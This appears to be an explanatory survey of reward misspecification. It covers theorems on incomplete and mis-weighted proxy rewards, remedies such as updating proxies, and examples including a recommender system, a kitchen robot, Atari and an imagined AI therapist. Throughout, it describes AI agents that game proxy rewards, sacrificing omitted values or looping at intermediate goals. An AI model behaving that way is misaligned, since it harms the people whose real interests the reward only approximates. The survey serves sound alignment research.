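The researchers also ran learned rewards on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen, with a box standing in for a cat. The robot was supposed to stay away from the cat and the stove and avoid pointing the knife at the cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the usual method still took the knife substantially closer to it after ten questions, and when they had neglected the stove, the knife went closer to the stove. The edited starting point kept the knife clear of both.

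The kitchen was small, so few trajectories stayed far from both the cat and the stove. Increasing the distance from one tended to reduce the distance from the other, and the neglected distance was the one that shrank. The direction of the knife was only weakly related to either distance. When direction was the neglected feature in the demonstrations, all the methods performed similarly, partly because the available trajectories varied so much in direction that useful comparisons were easy to find.

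The list of features can still be incomplete, and the features on it can be badly measured. In the kitchen, the robot measured its distance to the center of the cooktop, so it could pass close to the edge of the stove and still get a good score. The language model that removes irrelevant features can also remove relevant ones, because it is instructed to reject any feature whose effect on the task is unclear. If it wrongly rejects a feature, the method pulls that feature's weight toward zero. When the robot gives explanations, the method also assumes that each answer depends only on the neglected features the robot has named, so people's answers can't correct the mistake.

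A robot can't ask about a feature that is missing from its list. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which trains agents against the worst plausible reward, has the same limitation. Its method still applies when the features are a poor match for what people want, but the agent will probably behave poorly. Choosing meaningful features remains an unsolved problem.

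## When an incomplete objective ends in harm

An agent can sacrifice a feature that its objective omits and still leave people better off. Suppose a delivery robot that used to stand idle now puts all its effort into speed. It makes no effort to be quiet, but it made none before, and the parcels now arrive. Whether an incomplete objective does harm depends on what people had at the start and how much they value what the agent takes away.

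*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective is certain to cause harm. Neth (2026) replied that the paper's main condition fails to explain ordinary cases of harm, and proposed two simpler conditions.

### Features, costs and lower bounds

In the model, people care about L features. A state of the world is a list of feature values, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and its true value U(s) rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Resources are scarce, so the agent can't raise every feature at once. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C rises with every feature. Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ. The delivery robot fits this model with L = 3, C = x + y + z − 10 and lower bounds of zero.

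The designer picks J of the features, with J smaller than L, and writes a proxy that depends only on those. The proxy has to rise with each of them, but it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. True value, cost and proxy are all continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps. The model does not cover proxies that include every feature, but Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that those can do harm too.

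The agent begins at a starting state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. In the long run, its proxy score approaches the highest feasible score, or grows forever if there is no highest one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent, so their results apply to any optimization method that behaves this way. As Neth points out, such general results describe only the long run. Predicting how soon the harm appears would require further assumptions about the agent's path through the feasible states.

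### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

The first theorem is that if the agent settles at some state s*, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an omitted feature k is above its lower bound at s*.
2. Lower feature k slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy doesn't depend on k, and the cost falls.
3. Use the saving to raise one of the proxy's own features, j. Since the cost is continuous, a small enough increase keeps the state feasible.
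4. The proxy rises with j, so the new state has a higher proxy score than s*.
5. But the agent's score approaches the highest feasible score, so s* must have that score, and no feasible state can beat it. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

The proof requires the proxy to increase with each of its own features and the cost to increase with every feature, but it never uses a weighted sum. The result therefore comes from omitting features, not from linearity.

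In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer warned that the theorem depends heavily on these assumptions and that a hasty reader might think it deeper than it is. The reviewer's rough paraphrase was that if moving in one direction always leaves more to gain in the others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. The meta-reviewer, who weighed the individual reviews, had doubts about how the results apply to real systems, but NeurIPS accepted the paper partly because it put accepted lore into mathematical form.

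Neth observes that the proof doesn't require people to want more of the proxy's features. Suppose people care only about x, and a designer rewards y because x and y are usually correlated. If both use the same resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy disappears.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their first theorem unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. Judging whether it is bad requires comparing true values.

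### A recommender system with four features

Their example is a system that recommends content to the users of a website. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the plain sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four values can total at most 100:

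U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The best state is an even split of 5 each, for a true value of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is hardest, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality (A + B).

Suppose the system starts with a chronological ranking, which scores well on diversity and well-being, at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4). As the agent raises the two rewarded features equally and lowers the other two equally, the scores change as follows.

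| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. After the even split, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. By a proxy score of 12.8, the true value is back where it started. Raising the proxy from 14 to 14.1 then lowers the true value by almost 2 points. Because the constraint is curved, when revenue and engagement are already near their limit, the agent has to give up a great deal of diversity and well-being to raise them slightly.

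In this example, the proxy and the true value are both linear, and the proxy gives its two features the correct relative weights. All the harm comes from leaving out the other two features. Replacing A + B with √A + √B would not change the final state.

Choosing a different pair of features doesn't help. If the designers rewarded diversity and well-being instead, the true value would fall from the beginning, given this starting point, and again end at 14.1. Rewarding J of the four features equally leads to a true value of 10√J, which is 10 for one feature, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three, all below the starting value of 18.8. If the designers started from a worse ranking, with a true value of 8, rewarding one, two or three features would improve it.

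The loss in this example has a limit. A sum of squares rises with a feature only when the feature is zero or more, because a value of −5 uses as much of the budget as a value of 5. Even if community well-being could become negative, the agent would gain nothing by pushing it below zero. The omitted features therefore stop at zero, and the true value never falls below 14.1 at the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example to illustrate their second theorem, about losses without a limit. However, the example doesn't meet that theorem's assumption that cost always rises with every feature.

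### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem gives a condition under which every incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily costly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if optimizing the proxy is certain to end with a true value of u or less. Their condition, which Neth names Compactness, is that for every number u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have a true value of at least u form a compact set. The set includes such states even if they violate the lower bounds.

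A set of points is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. Here, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction either requires too many resources or pushes the true value below a given level.

The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every omitted feature and every number u, there is some number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever the feature's lower bound is below B. So when Compactness holds, the final true value will be as low as any number we choose, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough.

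An example from Neth shows how this works. There are two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, and the limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles how much of the limit that feature uses. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, which gives a true value of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the agent lowers y to its lower bound b and raises x as far as the limit allows, to log₂(20 − 2ᵇ).

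| Lower bound of y | Final x | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The value of x can't rise above 4.32 however low y goes, but the agent keeps lowering y because each reduction still frees a tiny amount of resources. The theorem's general proof follows the same pattern. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with a true value of at least u. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further, provided that feature is still above its lower bound. So the states with the highest proxy scores all have a true value below u, and the agent eventually reaches one.

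Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Lowering x by one unit allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to people. The agent can therefore lower x forever and keep making people better off. The state (−100, 105), for example, has a true value of 110. But if the proxy were x instead, the agent could end at (105, −100), with a true value of −95. When Compactness fails, an incomplete proxy can still lead to ruin, but it is no longer certain that every one will.

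If the true value and the cost are both linear and there are two or more features, Compactness always fails, because the features can change without limit in some direction without raising the cost or the harm. The guarantee that every incomplete proxy leads to ruin therefore holds only if the true value or the cost is nonlinear, though the proxy can be linear.

Diminishing returns are the natural source of such a curve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as

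(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the gain in true value per unit of resources spent on that feature. They prove that Compactness holds under three conditions. Sensitivity must never rise as the feature grows, and must shrink toward zero. The true value and the cost must both be sums of separate terms, one for each feature. And a unit of any feature must always cost at least some fixed minimum. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's first example breaks the last one, since a unit of y costs almost nothing when y is very negative, and yet Compactness holds there.

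### Neth's two objections to Compactness

Neth reconstructs the case against proxies as an argument with two premises: maximizing a proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum, and that outcome is bad. The conclusion is that maximizing a proxy is bad. He accepts the first premise, which the first theorem proves within the model. The second premise needs separate support, because the best state might be one in which the omitted features are at their minimum. He argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to provide that support.

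Compactness is too weak a condition because the lower bounds can prevent a loss. In the happiness and beauty example with lower bounds of zero, compactness holds, and maximizing happiness alone leads to a true value of 4.25. This is a loss from a start of (3, 3), which has a true value of 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), which has a true value of 4. The second theorem predicts harm only if beauty could fall far enough, and here it can't fall below zero. With a lower bound of −1, starting from (2, 2) would also end in a loss. Compactness doesn't depend on the actual lower bounds or the starting point, so it can't distinguish these cases.

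The compactness requirement is too strong because it excludes any value function with a floor. If no state can have a true value below 0, then every state that satisfies the cost limit has a true value of at least 0. The set of these states is unbounded because the cost limit alone doesn't stop features from falling forever, so compactness fails for u = 0.

To show that the floor makes no difference to the agent's behavior, Neth replaces the true value x + y with 1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, so the best state is still an even split. An agent that maximizes x still sacrifices beauty, and people who start at (3, 3) still end up worse off. Yet Compactness, which holds for the old function, fails for the new one. Neth adds that unbounded value functions cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, so a condition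 that requires them is unattractive.

Neither objection shows an error in the second theorem. The theorem is about unlimited losses, which a floor would rule out. Neth disputes using the theorem to explain ordinary harm, in which an agent improves a measure and leaves people somewhat worse off.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth offers two replacements for Compactness. One is Minimal Balance, which holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest possible true value. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to any of those states, because it drives all omitted features to their minimum.

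In the happiness and beauty example, the best state has about 3.32 units of each, so Minimal Balance holds whichever feature the proxy leaves out. It fails if increasing the omitted feature takes too much away from the other features to be worthwhile. Neth gives an example in which the limit is 2^(x + 3) + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Even at x = 0, the first term uses 8 of the 20 units, and raising x lowers y enough to reduce the true value. The best state is therefore x = 0 and y ≈ 3.58, which also maximizes the proxy. Compactness holds here too, so it doesn't imply Minimal Balance.

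To make Minimal Balance plausible, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of these people. In this analogy, Minimal Balance is the claim that the best overall agreement gives something to at least one person the proxy does not represent.

An agent that falls short of the best possible state may still improve on the present, so Neth's second condition, Actual Balance, compares the outcome with the starting state. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Together with the first theorem, Actual Balance guarantees that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

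When the proxy omits beauty and the lower bound is zero, no state without beauty has a true value above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for a start of (3, 3) and fails for a start of (2, 2), which matches the outcomes. In the recommender example, any state with one of the four features at zero has a true value of at most 17.3. The starting state has a true value of 18.8, so Actual Balance holds for every incomplete proxy, and all of them end in a loss.

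The path from (3, 3) shows why such a loss can be hard to foresee. At the start, the agent has spare resources and can raise x to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the true value from 6 to 6.58. It then starts trading beauty for happiness, and by (4, 2) the true value is back to 6. From there, it gives up the remaining two units of beauty for another quarter unit of happiness. Neth notes that Actual Balance also allows the true value to fall from the beginning, if the agent starts with no such room for improvement.

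The new conditions also depend less on the exact values assigned to states. Compactness can hold for one value function and fail for another that ranks all states in the same order. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance only on which states are the best. Someone who doubts that anyone can measure a state's exact value can still accept that some states are better than others.

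Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. In his example of the university department, papers now have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the case, and it can fail when the agent can produce large gains. Suppose the delivery robot starts at (3, 3, 3), with a true value of 5.20. With 10 units of effort, the highest true value it can reach without quiet is 4.47, which is below 5.20, so Actual Balance holds. With 20 units, it can reach 6.32, and Actual Balance fails. The more an agent can produce, the more important an omitted feature has to be for its loss to outweigh the gains in other features.

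Harm can also occur when Actual Balance fails. Suppose the delivery robot with 10 units starts at (2, 2, 2), where the true value is 4.24. Actual Balance fails because an even split between speed and tidiness would be worth 4.47. An agent with the proxy √x + √y would choose that split and leave people slightly better off, even though it reduces quiet to zero. An agent with the linear proxy 3x + 2y would put everything into speed, for a true value of 3.16. In this example, the harm relative to the start comes from combining the omission with a linear proxy.

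### How much a proxy costs

Whether to use a proxy also depends on how good the alternative is. Neth defines two measures of loss, both of which subtract the true value at the state that maximizes the proxy. The ideal proxy loss subtracts it from the highest possible true value, and the actual proxy loss subtracts it from the true value of the starting state. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive.

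In the happiness and beauty example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. The actual loss is 1.75 from a start of (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from a start of (2, 2). Finding out what people really want and optimizing that is better than optimizing the proxy if the effort reduces utility by less than 2.39. Otherwise the proxy is the better of the two, though from (3, 3) doing nothing would be better than optimizing the proxy.

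These figures apply when a single state maximizes the proxy. When several do, as when weights are tied, Neth suggests using the worst of them.

### Holding the omitted features fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of both. One is to forbid the agent to change any omitted feature. The designer takes the true value function, fixes the omitted features at their current values, and uses the result as the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value, because the omitted features have not changed.

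This remedy achieves more when more resources are unused. From (3, 3) in the happiness and beauty example, the agent raises happiness to 3.58 and stops, with a true value of 6.58, close to the best possible value of 6.64. The recommender system starts with almost all its resources in use, so with diversity and well-being fixed at 6.4, revenue and engagement can rise only from 3 to about 3.01 each. The remedy prevents the loss of 4.7 points but gives up nearly all of the 1.2 points that the system could have gained.

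Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. Existing methods for limiting an agent's impact try to restrict changes to the world as a whole, so they don't need a list of features. But a NeurIPS reviewer objected that holding the omitted features constant can be undesirable even when it is possible. If a nearby tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, an agent that must keep the height constant has to keep cutting the tree. Holding omitted features constant therefore suits only a world in which nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

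### Updating the proxy

The other remedy lets a person step in at regular intervals to check the state of the world. The person then keeps the agent's current proxy, switches the agent off or gives it a new proxy that also covers only J features.

Without further assumptions, an agent might destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature to gain a tiny amount of a rewarded one, and its proxy score would rise the whole time. A person can't rule this out in advance, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

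Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it changes each feature no more than it must to achieve its gain in proxy score. It may still take resources from diversity, but only to put them into revenue or engagement. Under this assumption, they prove that the true value rises with the proxy score, at least near the current state, if the proxy consists of the J features with the highest sensitivity. These are the features on which a unit of resources currently adds the most to the true value.

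In the recommender example, each unit of a feature adds 1 to the true value and raises the cost at a rate of 2sᵢ, so the feature's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.17, and diversity and well-being start with 0.08, so rewarding revenue and engagement is the right choice at first. The sensitivities become equal when every feature reaches 5, and the same proxy then starts to do harm.

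The person has to act before the agent leaves the region where the guarantee holds, which limits how fast the agent may change the world. According to a comment in Alignment Newsletter, the frequency of updates matters even if the agent could reverse all its changes. In Imbue's interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained that a proxy used in this way only has to give "local directions of improvement" and doesn't have to define what people want in the long run.

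This method can stall short of the best state, because its guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. With two features per proxy, it stalls at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where the true value is 19.2 instead of 20. Combining the two remedies solves the problem. The person puts the most and the least sensitive features into the proxy, and the agent holds all the others fixed.

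From (4, 4, 4, 7.2), the agent first evens out the 7.2 and one of the 4s, bringing both to 5.8. Under the next proxy, it evens out another 4 and one of the 5.8s, and under the last, the remaining 4 and 5.8. All four features are then at 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the highest true value, provided that Compactness holds, the true value has no increasing returns and costs don't rise more slowly as features grow.

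Evidence from language models suggests that updating a proxy helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The proxy in RLHF is a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training then adjusts a language model to raise the predicted score. The researchers replaced people with a much larger reward model so that the true value would be known.

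The researchers ran four rounds. In each, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized the language model against it. The gap between proxy and true value tended to shrink with each round, but for most variants the gains leveled off after three rounds, and every variant still had a small gap after the fourth. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones.

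This kind of reward model is a neural network with no list of named features, so the experiment tests the general idea of updating, not the specific rule based on sensitivity. The experiment also had a judge who could compare any two answers at any time.

### Measuring what the proxy leaves out

Neth objects that designers rarely have such a judge. They use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, yet the remedies require them to measure it. The proxy has to include different features as the state changes, so each must be measurable in principle. Ranking the features by sensitivity requires knowing the true value. Holding the omitted features fixed requires tracking features that may be impossible to track. The proof that the combined method converges also assumes Compactness, which excludes value functions with a lower bound.

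In 2020, the NeurIPS reviewer who raised the case of the tree similarly argued that a designer who knew the true value function well enough to compute sensitivities could simply give that function to the agent.

Sensitivities describe only the current state, so a person may be able to tell which features most need improvement now without being able to write down the value of every possible state. Website managers might notice that users see too much of the same content, for example, even if they have no formula for diversity. But they would still need a measure of diversity to include it in the next proxy. If the recommender system overshoots and reaches (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), the next proxy under the rule would consist of diversity and well-being, the features that were hardest to measure.

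According to Neth, requiring the agent to do well on several proxies at once has the same weakness, because all of them can leave out a feature that nobody can measure.

He suggests a less demanding procedure, which he calls chill optimization. People write the best proxy they can, let the agent optimize it until things start getting worse, then stop and try to write a better proxy. They need to know only whether the state is getting better or worse, not how good it is or the value of every feature. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state, or even improve on the starting one.

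Even this much knowledge can be hard to get. The true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a natural disaster, and people may then stop an agent that was helping. The effects on the omitted features may also appear late. In the recommender example, the best time to stop is at a proxy score of 10. If the managers notice the decline only at a score of 14, the true value has already dropped from 20 to 16, below its starting level of 18.8. An AI system also has to let people switch it off, which Neth thinks is a more tractable problem than finding the right proxy for every state.

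## The right features with the wrong weights

Even if designers can measure every feature that matters and include them all in the reward, they still have to choose the weights, which determine how much of one feature the agent will give up for more of another. In Neth's example, someone wants two features to different degrees but doesn't know the right weights, so they use the sum x + y. This proxy includes both features, but maximizing it can still lead to a poor outcome.

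### Two features and one budget

Let a and b be two nonnegative features that share a budget of 10 units, so a + b ≤ 10. The true value is 2a + b, and the proxy is a + 2b. An agent that maximizes the proxy puts the whole budget into b, which gives a proxy score of 20 but a true value of only 10. Putting the whole budget into a would have given a true value of 20, so with the wrong weights the agent gets only half of the achievable true value.

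As with omitted features, whether people end up worse off than before depends on where they started. They gain 10 if they started with nothing, but lose 5 if they started with 5 units of each, which is worth 15.

Since the feasible set has flat sides, the loss depends only on which weight is larger. With the proxy 1.6a + 1.5b, which badly understates how much more people want a, the agent still chooses (10, 0) and the loss is 0. With 1.5a + 1.6b, it chooses (0, 10) and the loss is 10. With the plain sum a + b, every split between a and b scores the same, so the true value could be anything from 10 to 20.

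### Tradeoff proxies

Cross and colleagues study such cases in general. They define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous function that rises with every feature people want more of, just as the true value does. Neither function has to be a weighted sum, and the two can differ only in how much of one feature makes up for a loss of another.

Their main theorem on these proxies assumes that the feasible set is bounded. It concerns the Pareto front, where no feature can improve unless another gets worse. The theorem is that, for any level of true value below the best achievable, some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring the true value down to that level or lower, given enough optimization, if and only if some point on the Pareto front has a true value that low. This holds wherever the agent starts and however it searches.

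The maximum of any tradeoff proxy must be on the front, because from any other point the agent can increase one feature without reducing any other, which raises the proxy's score. Conversely, every point on the front is the maximum of some proxy. To prove this, Cross and colleagues take any point on the front and construct a surface that touches the feasible set only there. They then build a proxy that has this surface as one of its contours, so the chosen point gets the highest score.

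Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its budget is fixed, so it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. Training has given the agent a proxy that rises with both features. The theorem implies that some proxy of this kind is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum.

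As an invented example, let a be satisfaction and b be meals, with a² + b² ≤ 100 and the same true value as before, 2a + b. The best point is about (8.9, 4.5), where the true value is 22.4. The proxy b + a³/1000 rises with both features, but a little satisfaction adds almost nothing to it. Its maximum is at (0, 10), where the true value is 10, the lowest on the front.

A linear proxy with positive weights can't have its maximum exactly there. With a + 2b, the agent chooses about (4.5, 8.9), which has a true value of 17.9. This is a 20% loss, compared with 50% for the same weights on the flat-sided set. With a + 10b, satisfaction falls to 1.0 and the true value to 11.9. A linear proxy can therefore drive satisfaction close to zero, but only if its weights are very lopsided.

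Including every feature does give some protection. The agent ends on the Pareto front, so it doesn't give up some of one feature without gaining more of another. It also rarely ends at the worst feasible state. That can happen only if, for some point on the front, no other feasible point is worse all round. The original budget set has no such point, because doing nothing is worse all round than every point on its front. But if the agent had to spend exactly 10 units, (0, 10) would be the worst state available, and an agent maximizing the proxy a + 2b would choose it. Cross and colleagues consider sets like this possible but unnatural.

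They say the same of sets on which every tradeoff proxy leads to the best state, such as a set where the agent can raise each feature to its maximum independently. The simulated driving task came fairly close to this, since a car could often do well on all four features at once.

The theorem shows that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but not that they are likely, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues considered a distribution that favors simple functions, since machine learning seems to have such a bias. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a given proxy can be made as probable or improbable as you like by choosing the language.

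### A bound on the loss

If the true value and the proxy are both weighted sums of the same features, the size of the error limits the damage. Let w be the true weights and v the proxy weights. Let p be the feasible point with the highest true value, and q the point the agent chooses. The loss is

w·p − w·q = (w − v)·(p − q) + v·(p − q).

The last term is zero or negative, because q has the highest proxy score. Dropping it gives

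loss ≤ (w − v)·(p − q) ≤ |w − v| × |p − q|,

where the bars stand for length. The loss is at most the size of the weight error times the distance between the two best points.

In the budget example, the weight error is (1, −1), with length 1.41, and the two points are 14.1 apart. The bound is therefore 20, twice the actual loss of 10. Doubling all the proxy weights would change the bound but not the agent's behavior, so we should scale the proxy to match the true weights as closely as possible before computing the bound.

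The bound implies that a small error in the weights loses little value, even if it makes the robot jump to the wrong corner, because both corners have almost the same true value near the switching point. If a person's true weights are 2.1 for speed and 2 for tidiness, and the robot uses 1.9 and 2, it goes to the wrong corner, but the outcome is worth 20 instead of 21. This depends on the true value being linear. If people wanted a balance of speed and tidiness, both corners would be poor.

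The other factor in the bound is distance, which can be large even when the weight error is tiny. Suppose a delivery robot can earn up to 10 points for deliveries, and each meter it drives causes 0.01 points of wear. The designer mistakenly rewards each meter with 0.01 points, perhaps to keep the robot moving. For simplicity, suppose the robot can make all its deliveries however far it drives. The best true value is 10, which the robot would reach by avoiding unnecessary driving, but it will drive as far as it can because the designer's reward increases with every meter.

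| Farthest the robot can drive | True value | Loss | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 meters | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 100,000 meters | −990 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The weight error is 0.02 in every row. It does almost no harm in a small yard but outweighs all the deliveries when the robot can roam a city.

### Approximation and generalization

The bound is relevant to an argument about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. When Karwowski and colleagues presented their paper on the forum LessWrong in 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, an agent that optimizes it loses at most 2ε, because the errors at two states can add up, as in Sadigh's driving model. Serious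 harm therefore requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere.

Wentworth's examples are familiar stories about incentives. A colonial government tried to get rid of snakes by paying for dead ones, and people began to farm snakes. Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In both stories, the measure may have worked before it was rewarded, but it failed completely once the reward changed what people did.

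The 2ε argument is correct, and it gives the same answer as the weight bound in the budget example, where the true value minus the proxy is a − b. This difference is at most 10 in absolute value, so the loss is at most 20. But Wentworth's condition is about scores, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee small errors in the scores. For the robot that gets 0.01 points per meter, the proxy is within 0.2 points of the true value if the robot can drive 10 meters, but can be off by as much as 2,000 points if it can drive 100,000. A designer who tested the robot in the yard would find that the proxy was a good approximation there, but it would fail to generalize to the city. With linear rewards, a small approximation error can cause a generalization failure when the features grow.

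A co-author replied that much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "close". The paper measures the distance between two rewards by the angle between them, counting all states and actions equally. Two rewards can look close on the states that one policy usually visits and still be far apart by this measure. As optimization changes the agent's policy, the agent may reach states where the rewards differ.

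Two other results by Cross and colleagues show why agreement on most states isn't enough. In the first, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. Its values match people's on three of them, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and a random test would be very unlikely to find a single such error. The second result is that in continuous worlds, however strict a test on randomly sampled states is, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst state. Cross and colleagues construct this proxy by adding a spike at the worst state, thin enough for the test to miss. They call the construction unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

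A linear proxy can't contain such a spike if the true value is linear in the same features. The error is then also a weighted sum of those features, so it grows in proportion as they are scaled up. If it is at most ε whenever all features are between 0 and 1, it is at most 100ε when they are between 0 and 100. Designers who know the range of each feature can use this to estimate the worst case, which they couldn't do for a flexible function such as a neural network.

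Features can also grow because the agent keeps collecting them over time. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that the best general bounds on the loss from an approximate reward are about

2/(1 − γ) × (largest error at any state),

where γ is the discount factor. The loss can be 20 times the largest error if γ is 0.9, and 200 times if it is 0.99. The commenter called such bounds "horrible."

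### A small reward for an intermediate goal

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a simple example to show that an error that accumulates over time can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will keep serving vegetables when it could have looked for healthier ice cream.

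Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent chooses to move, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability at each step, and otherwise remains where it is.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

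With M = 20 and a probability of 1 in 100, a full trip takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, from staying at the instrumental goal forever.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 1 point at the instrumental goal, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. A full trip now earns 21 points, or 0.21 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 point per step, so the agent goes there and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

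The outcome depends on how long the agent has to wait in the common state:

| Chance of leaving the common state | Average trip, in steps | Proxy reward per step for full trips | Proxy reward per step for staying | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 17 | 1.24 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 in 19 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 or −1 (a tie) |
| 1 in 100 | 102 | 0.21 | 1 | −1 |

This is a linear reward whose features are the shares of time the agent spends in each state. With a chance of 1 in 100, the agent can spend at most 1/102 of its time at the terminal goal, so a weight of 20 adds at most 0.20 per step. It can spend nearly all its time at the instrumental goal, so a weight of 1 adds up to 1 per step. The error looks small compared with M, but it affects the feature with by far the larger range.

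Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of reward and value. The value of a state is the total reward an ideal agent can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 19.8. The instrumental goal has a value of 18.6, because an agent there is one step away from 20 points. A proxy that is 90% reward and 10% value gives the instrumental goal 0.96 points, which is enough to trap the agent. In this example, any proxy with more than about 6% value traps the agent.

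They prove that for any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. This is consistent with the bound on the loss, because they fix the error first and then choose an environment sensitive to it. In any one such environment, a small enough share of value would do no harm.

Preference learning can produce this mixture. People who compare two short clips often consider where each clip is heading as well as what happens in it. Standard algorithms assume that people judge only what happens in the clip, so the algorithms assign the expected future reward to the states shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do consider where clips are heading, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the learned reward can equal the value up to a constant.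 In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal even when the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 15. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar failure in 2018 when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent could have collected the final reward only once.

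Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practice resisting a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If the proxy rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist scores highest by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The researchers expect the same problem wherever high rewards are rare but an agent can often return to a promising state that has little worth in itself. Their theorems about the resulting harm cover only the three-state example, and they leave a general result to future work.

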